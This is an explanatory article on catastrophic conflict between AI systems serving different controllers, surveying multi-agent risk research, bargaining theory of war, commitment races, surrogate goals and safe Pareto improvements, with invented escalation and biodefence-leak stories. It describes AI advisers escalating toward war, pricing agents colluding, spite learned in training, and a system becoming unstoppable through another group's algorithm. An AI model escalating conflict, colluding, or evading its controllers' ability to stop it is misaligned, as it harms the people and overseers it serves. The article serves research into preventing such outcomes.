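# Catastrophic conflict between AI systems controlled by different people: war and engineered pandemics

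## What the danger is and how it differs from other AI risks

Catastrophic conflict between AI systems is a hypothetical risk in which systems working for different governments, companies or groups interact and cause a disaster that none of the people in charge wanted. The main concerns are a war between major states and an engineered pandemic. The systems' interaction can cause this harm even if every system does exactly what its owner asked.

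A *controller* is the person, company or state whose instructions an AI system follows; many researchers say "principal". A *language model* is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions, make plans and, if given tools, take actions. An *AI agent* takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision, for example to plan and book a whole journey. *Escalation* is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, and it is *inadvertent* if no side intended it. A world is *multipolar* when several parties hold comparable AI power and none dominates. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses "multipolar" more loosely, to include even the years of American predominance after the Cold War, because other states could still check the United States.

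### Three conditions, and where they blur

In this scenario, harm arises from the interaction of at least two AI systems with different controllers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead. This lethal failure of automation in war falls outside the scenario because one system was enough to cause it.

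Misuse is also different from conflict between AI systems. A terrorist who uses a language model to help make a pathogen needs no rival system, and keeping dangerous tools away from dangerous people would stop him. In a conflict between AI systems, the controllers may be cautious officials whom no such restriction would exclude. Bales, using a classification from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, separates misuse from accidents and from systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many parties and involve no single acute event. A war that two AI advisers bring on fits none of these categories well. It has many contributors, like a systemic harm, but it can begin with a single acute event.

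Another risk is an AI system that pursues its own goals. Such a system lacks *intent alignment*, the property of trying to do what its controller wants. Much AI safety research aims at this property, but Hammond and colleagues argue that it is not enough, because capable agents that serve their controllers faithfully may still produce disastrous outcomes together, even when the agents' goals are nearly identical. They do not estimate how often this would happen. They concede that faithful agents can do little to improve matters if their controllers are set on harming each other. But they think that disputes in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss are rare, and that well-meaning people get drawn into conflicts all the time.

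Real cases will not always fit a single category. A government that orders a biological weapon is misusing AI by any ordinary standard, even if it gave the order only because of alarming reports about a rival's laboratory. Loss of control can also begin with an interaction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key mental ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm, acquires the ability, and can no longer be stopped, although neither group built an unstoppable machine. People may also control a system in name only, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists agents that act faster than their overseers as a risk factor. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),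 a study that drew on 272 experts, suspected that interaction between agents would be a main route to loss of control, because people would come to depend on millions of them too heavily to switch them off.

### Two illustrations

Both of the following stories are invented, and serve only to show the mechanism.

Two neighbouring states, North and South, dispute an island. Each general staff has an AI adviser that analyses satellite images and radio traffic and recommends precautions. When North holds a naval exercise, South's adviser recommends spreading the air force over several airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground. The advice is sound, but North's adviser has records of past wars in which air forces dispersed shortly before they struck. It raises its estimate of the chance of an attack and recommends fuelling the missiles, which South's adviser detects.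 Each round takes minutes. The officers who approve the steps see a rising estimate, and none of them wants to be the one who ignored it. By evening a frightened crew fires on a patrol boat. Both advisers did what their controllers had asked, which was to protect them against surprise.

The second story is slower. Two governments run biodefence programmes, and each suspects the other of building weapons. Each tells its AI research agents to make sure that the country has a vaccine against anything the rival might possess. Vaccines have to be tested against pathogens, so the agents propose making the most likely ones. The rival's agents track equipment purchases and scientists who have stopped publishing, and correctly report that a laboratory is making dangerous organisms, but they have no evidence of why. Each programme responds by adding more pathogens to the list it plans to make. After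 some years both countries store pathogens that nobody would have made without the other's programme, and one day a technician carries one home. Bales notes that pathogens have leaked even from highly secure facilities.

Both plots would still work if human analysts replaced the AI systems. The stories therefore leave open the main question, which is whether AI makes such chains of events more likely, or worse, than they already were.

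### From one person and one machine to many of each

In ARCHES, an agenda of twenty-nine research directions, Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with one person delegating a task to one AI system. They called this single/single delegation and distinguished it from single/multi (one person, many systems), multi/single (many people, one system) and multi/multi delegation (many people, many systems). Conflict between AI systems controlled by different people arises in the multi/multi setting.

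Their argument for taking it seriously is what they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose someone learns how to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. The number of people involved will grow, because outsiders will want a share in controlling the system and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The number of systems will grow too, because the creators can earn money by selling copies and other laboratories have strong reasons to rebuild what they have seen work. The prediction about rebuilding has held up. Five years later, Hammond and colleagues pointed to new developers, including DeepSeek, that had reached the state of the art with cheaper models.

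Having many AI systems need not lead to disaster, and Critch and Krueger describe a hopeful view and a gloomy one. On the hopeful view, people will coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did in 1987 when they banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fourteen years after the scientific discovery. The gloomy view rests on the First World War, in which tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun, and on the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, to which the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed. Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two views, and they recommend preparing for the worse case. The time available to respond matters a good deal here, because North and South in the story had only an afternoon, while the ozone negotiators had years.

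ARCHES provides a structure for thinking about the danger but little information about the danger itself. It considers only human extinction, sets aside the weapons (including biological ones) that AI might help people develop, and states that it does not argue that catastrophe is likely.

### Failure modes and risk factors

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation among AI systems, published a report by Hammond and forty-three co-authors in February 2025. The report sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

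*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that want the same thing. In one of the report's experiments, two language models were trained on different countries' rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass, so one pulled right and the other left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. *Conflict* is failure among agents whose goals partly differ. The definition covers any outcome where one party could be made better off without making another worse off. That includes lawsuits, overfishing and war, since the sides in a war could in principle have divided the spoils the same way without the destruction. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs keeping prices high at customers' expense.

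Conflict is the failure mode that matters most for war and pandemics, and the one that better engineering is least likely to remove. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, with shared protocols as the cure for miscoordination. It also claims that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift into conflict or collusion whatever their safety training. That claim holds only for agents that actually maximise a fixed measure of benefit to themselves, and whether language models do this is an empirical question.

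Hammond and colleagues then name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Some of the applications to war below are theirs, and the others extend their point.

- *Information asymmetries.* One side knows what the other does not. States that are unsure of each other's strength and aims can stumble into a costly war that both could have avoided.
- *Network effects.* Small faults spread or grow as they pass through a network. When the team had a language model rewrite 100 news articles again and again, the share of factual questions that a model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An intelligence report that reaches a commander through a chain of AI summaries could decay in the same way.
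- *Selection pressures.* Training and purchasing decide which traits survive. A defence ministry that keeps whichever planning system beats the others in simulated battle may be selecting for aggression.
- *Destabilising dynamics.* Each system reacts to the other's reaction. An arms race has this form, with each side's new weapons serving as the other side's reason to buy more.
- *Commitment and trust.* On one account of 1914, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia had no credible way to promise that it would not expand. Binding promises bring a hazard of their own: the Soviet Perimeter system, which was to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the leadership was dead, left little chance of calling off a launch once something had triggered it.
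- *Emergent agency.* A group of systems can do what no member can. Separate AI tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds.
- *Multi-agent security.* Many connected agents open new ways to attack. Where agents cannot reliably verify who sent a message, an attacker can pose as a third state and set two others against each other.

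The factors overlap, and they can follow one another within a single crisis. Hammond and colleagues describe a conflict that starts from an information asymmetry, escalates through destabilising dynamics and goes unresolved for lack of trust, which is nearly what happens between North and South. Some factors have less support than others. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study.

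### The general argument

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a short 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, states the general worry that advanced AI will create or worsen situations that compel the parties to act against their own interests. The premises of the argument are as follows, with catastrophe in place of the existential disaster that the page discusses.

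1. In some situations each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Arms races are the usual example.
2. Several parties of comparable power will delegate important decisions to advanced AI systems.
3. On balance, this delegation will make such situations more frequent or more harmful.
4. Some of the situations that AI worsens can end in catastrophe, such as a major war or a pandemic.

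Therefore advanced AI raises the risk of catastrophe, even if every system has intent alignment.

Hardly anyone disputes that such situations exist. The claim about delegation is less certain because it assumes a multipolar world, which Bales states as an assumption but does not argue for. If one party came to dominate, this danger would shrink and the concentration of power would take its place.

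The argument depends mainly on whether AI would, on balance, make catastrophic conflict more likely. AI Impacts notes that AI agents able to respond to attacks could make a nuclear stand-off more or less dangerous, and that better information about who is ahead can ease an arms race, since a race depends on some doubt about the winner. Although they warn of the dangers, Hammond and colleagues allow that a robust AI system might handle a crisis better than people do, because it could take in more information, consider more possible outcomes and give honest estimates of its own uncertainty. But they add that the motive for adopting such systems is often to gain an advantage over a competitor.

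AI Impacts objects that worse dynamics do not obviously threaten humanity's existence, and it knows of no case where the outcome was that bad. This is a serious objection to a claim about extinction, but a much weaker one to a claim about catastrophe, because the First World War was a catastrophe and happened without AI. However, the argument needs AI to worsen the dangerous situations in particular. The page's examples of worsening concern price comparison, cheap labour and pesticides, and AI could make all of those worse without affecting nuclear crises.

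### Evidence about an event that has never happened

No interaction between AI systems with different controllers has yet caused a war or pandemic. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement of the Hammond study, acknowledged that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Of the study's thirteen case studies, seven summarise earlier research, three are new experiments and three come from history. The historical ones concern petrol prices in Germany, the flash crash and automated weapons. The only deaths in the weapons case were those of the two men in the British plane, who were killed by a single system.

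*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the standard tests, concludes that testing agents one at a time cannot predict collusion, cascading failures and similar effects. Bales suggests a reasonable standard for such cases. Before a mission, NASA looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, without waiting for proof that one of them will occur. This standard justifies investigating a danger but does not tell us how probable it is.

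The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the argument. Game theory can show that rational parties may fight under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Simulated nuclear crises and laboratory games show how language models behave when no lives are at stake. Markets have real stakes and real rival owners, but the losses are financial. The military record includes real near-disasters, but most involved older machines, with people at the decisive points. Evidence from biology bears on how much damage a pathogen could do and how hard it is to make, but not on whether rivalry between AI systems would lead anyone to make one.

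These kinds of evidence measure different things, so it would be a mistake to add them up as though they were repeated measurements of one quantity. A hundred simulated wars that end badly don't show whether a general would follow a model's advice. Agreement between two kinds of evidence can also be weaker support than it seems. A language model in a wargame and one in a bargaining experiment have learned from much the same human writing, so they may share a bias that neither study can detect.

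## Theory: why capable systems might fight when a settlement would serve both

Wars recur even though the two sides could have divided the spoils without the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war and asked what stops two governments from settling instead. He set aside leaders who misjudge their situation and leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Both kinds plainly exist, but he wanted to know whether war could happen without them.

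Fearon argued that some wars happen without anyone making a blunder. This matters for AI because more capable systems should make fewer blunders, so better AI advisers would make war rarer if every war resulted from one.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses worth a to A and b to B, in the same units. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b.

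A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − a to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means giving A less than p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*, which has width a + b and so exists whenever war harms either side. If the territory is worth 100, A would win with probability 0.6, and war would do 10 worth of damage to A and 5 to B, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 65.

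This result shows that some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. States may fight because no world government stops them, or because each side expects to gain more than it will lose, but neither reason explains why they passed over a settlement that would have given both even more.

Fearon's argument that both sides would prefer some settlement to war rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability p that a given side would win, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the sides can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

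### Private information

*Private information* is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. Suppose A does not know how much a war would harm B. The harm is 30 with probability q, perhaps because B's public is tired of fighting, and 5 otherwise. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war.

If B's cost is 5, B expects 40 − 5 = 35 from a war, so it accepts any demand up to 65. If B's cost is 30, B expects only 10 and accepts any demand up to 90. A's two sensible choices are to demand 65, which B accepts in either case, or 90, which B accepts only if its cost is 30.

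- Demand 65. B always accepts, and A gets 65.
- Demand 90. The high-cost B accepts, and A gets 90. The low-cost B fights, and A gets 60 − 10 = 50. On average A gets 90q + 50(1 − q), which is 50 + 40q.

The larger demand is better for A when 50 + 40q > 65, or q > 0.375. At q = 0.5, it gives A an expected 70 and an even chance of war. A can rationally accept this risk for the chance of a better deal, much as someone selling a house risks losing the buyer by holding out for a high price.

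A can't find out how much B would lose in a war just by asking. If a B that would lose a lot passes for one that would lose little, it keeps 35 instead of 10, so both kinds of B would give the same answer. Fearon therefore attributes the war to whatever keeps the two sides from sharing this information. Ignorance alone doesn't explain it, because both sides would like to avoid the losses of a war.

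B could try to back up its words with an act that a bluffer would not dare to copy, such as mobilising its army. But such acts tend to carry a real risk of war. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such a warning as bluster.

Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack. Fearon argues that Japan might well have shared this information if doing so could have won concessions from Russia. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and a detailed account of the plan would have helped them defeat it.

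### Commitment problems

Wars can also happen when neither side has secrets. Suppose the territory yields 100 in each of two periods, and a war now decides who gets the yield from both. B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 now to 0.1 in the second period, when B will make the offer. War reduces A's payoff by 10 whenever it happens.

If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, a war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to A, so B can offer it nothing and A will have to accept. Since peace gives A at most 100 in total, A attacks.

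If B's cost of war is 5, B expects 0.4 × 200 − 5 = 75 from fighting now. Suppose B instead gave A everything in the first period and 15 in the second. A would have 115 and B would have 85, and both can see that this is better than war. But A knows that B will be strong enough by the second period to keep the 15. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its word.

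The shift in power has to be large to cause a war. If A's chance fell only to 0.3, a later war would be worth 20 to A, so B would have to offer that much, and peace could bring A 120. In Fearon's version, which runs over infinitely many periods, the declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The rising side's chances of victory before and after the shift are p₁ and p₂, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to the next period's gains compared with this one's.

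A attacks to avoid having to accept worse peace terms once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack. Reassurance about B's intentions therefore would not help, but B could help by giving up some of its new strength. A state has the same motive to attack a rival that is about to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. An attack on a rival that is expected to be stronger later is called a *preventive attack*.

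An advantage for whoever strikes first creates a separate commitment problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.5 if it has to defend. A now needs at least 70 − 10 = 60 to forgo a surprise attack. If B's cost is 5, B will attack rather than leave A more than 50 + 5 = 55. Both sides still prefer some deals to war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by breaking the deal. Fearon doubted that leaders have often faced a case this extreme, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable settlements and make the other problems harder to solve. Automated attacks on an enemy's computer networks could increase such advantages, but the model doesn't show by how much.

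Fearon also considered prizes that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing than the others because they could in principle take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery for the throne, for example, would avoid war if the sides could trust the loser to respect the result. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, a textbook chapter that applies this theory to AI agents, still lists indivisible prizes as a separate cause of conflict, alongside shifts of power and problems of information.

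Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The example with private information fits his point, because at q = 0.5 A makes the same demand in every case, and whether there is a war depends on which kind of B it happens to face.

### Incompatible commitments

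Fearon assumed that two sides will find a good way of avoiding war if one exists and neither has a reason to depart from it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) dropped this assumption in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays about war between AGI systems. Two rational agents can each make the best choice given what they expect the other to do and still end up in conflict.

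The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. The payoffs below are from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

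Let r be the probability A assigns to B daring. Daring then gives A 5 − 14r on average, and swerving gives it 3 − 2r, so daring is better if r is below one in six. The same goes for B. If each side thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will dare, both dare and both get −9.

Suppose the drivers can lock their steering wheels. If B sees A lock its wheel first, B must choose between payoffs of 1 and −9, so it swerves. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, even before finding out what the other has done, and if both hurry, both may end up with locked wheels. This is a *commitment race*. It can end in *incompatible commitments*, which are binding demands that each side made before it knew the other's and that cannot both be met. In the territorial dispute, A might instruct its AI system to accept no less than 60 of the 100, while B instructs its own to accept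 no less than 45, which would leave A with 55. Neither demand is unreasonable by itself, since both fall within the bargaining range of 50 to 65 for A, but together they add up to 105.

A head of state can usually find a way out of a rash promise, but an AI system that its controller has built to carry out a threat whatever happens might not be able to back down. This would make its threats very effective.

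### Preferences for conflict

So far both sides have cared only about their own gains and losses. A *spiteful* agent also gains something from the other's losses, and this shrinks the bargaining range. In the earlier dispute over 100, with p = 0.6 and costs of 10 and 5, the range was between 50 and 65. If each side counts every unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the range narrows to between 55 and 60. If each counts it as a whole unit, the range disappears, because an equal loss to both sides no longer counts as a loss to either.

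In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the essay in the series that deals with causes, Clifton and colleagues call pure spite unlikely but worry more about weaker forms, which make war less bad for the agent and so make all the other problems worse. They say other preferences have the same effect, including a taste for risk and an unforgiving preference for punishing an opponent forever over settling for second best.

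Training could make a system spiteful without anyone intending it. A training process that keeps whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents rewards an agent for losing one point if the opponent loses two. Biologists have used this kind of pressure to explain how spite could evolve in animals. An AI system could also learn biases from human behaviour that the humans themselves would disown, and fail to correct for them. These are arguments by analogy, and the essay reports no measurements of spite in trained systems. They do suggest a low-effort precaution, which is to avoid training regimes that reward relative success, provided that the agents stay competitive without them.

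### Why better bargainers might still fight

AI systems might have ways of avoiding war that governments lack. An AI system could let the other side examine a copy of it to check that it isn't bluffing, which a human general cannot do. Two systems could also bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. If these methods worked perfectly, they would solve the problem of private information and many commitment problems. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AGI systems might fight anyway.

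The systems may not have time to design successors that others can inspect. This could take a lot of time and effort, and a developer that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The pressure is strongest early on, while several projects are still close in capability.

Early AI systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they can examine an opponent's inner workings, build a successor or foresee how their own commitments will interact. Until they gain those abilities, they would bargain little better than people do, but with more dangerous means of fighting.

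Lastly, some obstacles to disclosure may remain however capable the systems are. If the only way to learn how willing an opponent is to fight is by simulating that opponent in thousands of hypothetical situations, disclosure could require too much computation. It could also be impossible to verify that what the opponent has disclosed is genuine. Clifton and colleagues have in mind vast AI civilisations in the far future, so this reason is the least relevant to a war in the coming decades.

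Even if AI systems could disclose information and make commitments perfectly, they could still make incompatible commitments, since one side has to commit before knowing everything the other will do. Partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them, some of which it will have to carry out. Clifton and colleagues say that unpublished modelling at their organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports this, but outsiders cannot check it.

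This theory applies to agents that maximise their expected benefit. Clifton and colleagues claim that their list of causes is complete for such agents, apart from a few implausible cases. The list leaves out errors, such as an AI system misreading a radar image or becoming confused by a long conversation, just as Fearon's left out irrational leaders. The theory therefore covers the wars that would still happen without such errors, which are only part of the risk from systems that make them.

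### Why intent alignment may not be enough

Clifton and colleagues argue that two things have to go wrong for intent-aligned systems to enter what they call unendorsed conflict, which is conflict that the controller would not have approved, on reflection, when putting the system to work. First, a system must lack some skill needed for cooperation, or misunderstand what its controller wants about cooperation. Second, consulting the controller, which an intent-aligned system would be expected to do before starting a war, must fail to prevent the conflict.

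A system may understand that its controller wants to keep an island without understanding how much loss of life the controller would accept to keep it. The controller may not have decided that, let alone how to reason through a commitment race. The crisis may also move too quickly for the system to consult the controller. Or the system may consult too late, because it has already made a binding threat that looked harmless weeks earlier.

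The argument establishes that intent alignment does not guarantee peace, but not how large the remaining risk is. Clifton and colleagues agree that some questions can be put off, because intent-aligned AGI, if people get it, could research bargaining much faster than people can today. But a system could make catastrophic commitments before anyone does this research, so they recommend preparing a manual for the people who will supervise early systems, on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to forbid.

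### Programs that read each other

Several proposals try to use abilities that AI systems could have and governments lack. The oldest is based on *program equilibrium*, in which each side delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the code of the other side's program before acting.

In a simple model, two states each choose in secret whether to disarm or arm. If both disarm, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither can bind itself to disarm, both arm, because each does better by arming whatever the other does. Now suppose each state instead submits a program to choose for it, and A submits this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, disarm. Otherwise, arm." B gets 3 if it submits the same text and at most 1 if it submits anything else, because A's program then arms. So B copies the program, A has no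 reason to change its own for the same reason, and both disarm.

Requiring identical text is brittle, because one extra space would restart the arms race. A more forgiving design, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Both designs rely on strong assumptions: the displayed code is the code that runs, the controllers cannot override it, and each program can work out what the other will do. The last assumption might hold for a short program, but a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what it would do in a crisis.

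Even when the assumptions hold, the two sides still have to choose between possible settlements, which puts them back in a game like Chicken. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld recount, Tennenholtz (2004), Kalai and others proved "folk theorems" for commitments like these, under which the players can sustain any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as it gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone. This solves the problem of trust, but it means that a settlement that gives A 52 and one that gives A 63 are both equilibria.

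### Conditional disclosure

Where private information is the obstacle to a settlement, an agent that can prove what it knows may have a reason to do so. The strongest agents reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give way. Silence now shows that an agent is not among the strongest, so the next strongest gain nothing from it and reveal their strength too. The same reasoning then applies to each weaker group in turn, a process economists call *unravelling*. It breaks down if the proof also gives away other information, as it would have for Japan in 1904.

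Conditional disclosure, which DiGiovanni and Clifton worked out in a 2022 paper, is a remedy for this. Clifton and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has two secrets, its military strength and the details of a new weapon, and cannot prove the first without exposing the second. The remedy has the following steps.

1. The agent offers to disclose both, on condition that the opponent commits itself not to use what it learns about the weapon.
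2. The opponent makes the commitment in a form that the agent can verify.
3. The agent discloses, and both sides work out who would probably win a war.
4. They hold a lottery with those odds, and the winner takes the prize.

With the numbers used earlier, A would win the lottery with probability 0.6. It would expect 60 from the lottery and 50 from a war. B would expect 40 from the lottery and at most 35 from a war. The two agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the information needed for the bargain, so that neither has to rely on the other's promise.

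DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that agents who can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available. Clifton and colleagues conclude that if such agents fail to disclose, disclosure must have been infeasible. That conclusion seems too strong, because agents can miss a good equilibrium even when one is available, as Clifton and colleagues themselves stress when discussing Chicken. Disclosure would also be very difficult in practice, because a government would have to let a rival's software examine the system that plans its defence, and trust that nothing leaks except the odds.

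### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is meant to make the collision harmless, whereas the methods so far are meant to prevent it. Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a business owner, Bob, who hands some of his decisions to an AI agent.

1. Alice wants Bob out of the local market. She can threaten to spend $100 on advertisements that attack his business.
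2. Bob gives his agent an extra goal. It must care about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100. This costs her the same as the advertisements, and it works just as well on the agent.
4. If the agent gives in, Alice gets what she would have got anyway. If it refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

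Bob doesn't have to judge how strong his bargaining position is, and Alice is no worse off than before, so she has no reason to object. But Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about money being burned. She also has no particular reason to switch to threatening to burn money, since both threats work equally well. Bob could have his agent resist the harmful threat slightly more often, but this would leave him worse off if Alice didn't notice the surrogate goal and made the harmful threat anyway.

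Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can have a surrogate goal. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. They wanted the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one. Two methods worked about equally well, and much better than explaining the goal in the prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other split the task into three separate queries, in which the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The last query doesn't mention surrogate goals, because the model might be less likely to give in if the prompt revealed that the threat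 was harmless.

The three-query method also had the fewest side effects, both on standard tests of ability and in 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody had made a threat. The further training used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how easily one could give this goal to a current model. The tests covered only the target of the threat, not whether someone like Alice would believe that the target had the goal and change her threat because of it.

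For war, the hardest part is likely to be convincing the adversary. If South's system treated a missile fired into empty sea as seriously as one fired at a port, North could threaten the sea, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat. But South would have to be willing to surrender an island to stop a missile from landing in empty water. Any government would be tempted to override its system at that point, so North would have reason to doubt that threatening the sea would work.

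### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) called a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have played the original game, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won. This matters in Chicken if each side expects the other to swerve, because each then expects a payoff of 5 and no fixed division of the gains will satisfy both.

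*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs such improvements with programs that renegotiate. The programs first compute what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful, as when A demands 60 and B demands 45, and both programs contain a suitable renegotiation procedure, they move to an outcome that is better for both. One worry is that making incompatible demands less harmful will encourage both sides to demand more in the first place.

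Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by keeping the incentives of the original game intact. In their main example, a game of Chicken, B has a third option. It can concede, which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never concede without an agreement, because swerving always gives it more. But an agreement can use this option, since A can pay B out of the 8. Before playing, the two sides sign a binding contract. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they will reveal the papers together, and the words will determine what happens.

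- If both wrote "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 4.
- If only A wrote "dare", B concedes and A pays it 3.
- If only B wrote "dare", B concedes and A pays it 5.
- If both wrote "dare", a random device makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

The contract leads to these payoffs.

| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

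Every number is half the corresponding number in the original game plus 2.5, so writing "dare" is worth it under the same condition as daring was before, which is that the other side has a probability below one in six of doing the same. Two players who would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare". They lose 2 each on average instead of 9, and no outcome is worse for either side than the corresponding outcome in the original game.

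Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, that they never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other player does, and that they can make binding agreements and payments of any size. Theorists have been trying to justify this reasoning more rigorously. For example, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how to infer that one game is better than another for everyone without first predicting how people would play either. AI systems might satisfy the first assumption more easily than people, if controllers can instruct a system to act as it would have acted in the original game, but binding payments would be harder to arrange between hostile states.

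This example also depends on the option to concede. In the plain version of Chicken, where every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, payments between the two players cannot produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outsider. The players promise to avoid the crash in all cases, and to pay 24 to the holder of a certificate if both of them wrote "dare". They sell the certificate in advance and share the proceeds. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the certificate is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds, and at that price the players together expect 6, the most the game can give. But the buyer profits when both players write "dare", so the scheme depends on the buyer having no influence over them, which would be hard to guarantee in an international crisis.

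To see how widely such methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and much larger. Since the payoffs were random, this is evidence about games in general, not about the kind that states play in a crisis. Many games have several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Allowing payments tended to make that disagreement harder to settle. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could commit in layers, so that if their demands clash they go to a second round of bargaining, and to a third if the second fails. Each layer gives them another chance to agree, but their new demands might also be incompatible.

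## Theory: races to build AGI and the incentive to strike first

Surrogate goals and binding contracts can help only once there are AI systems able to use them. The competition to build such systems is itself dangerous, because a developer may neglect safety to finish first, and a state that expects to lose may attack the leader while it still can.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the pressure to neglect safety. Their rules are as follows.

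- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' *enmity*. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

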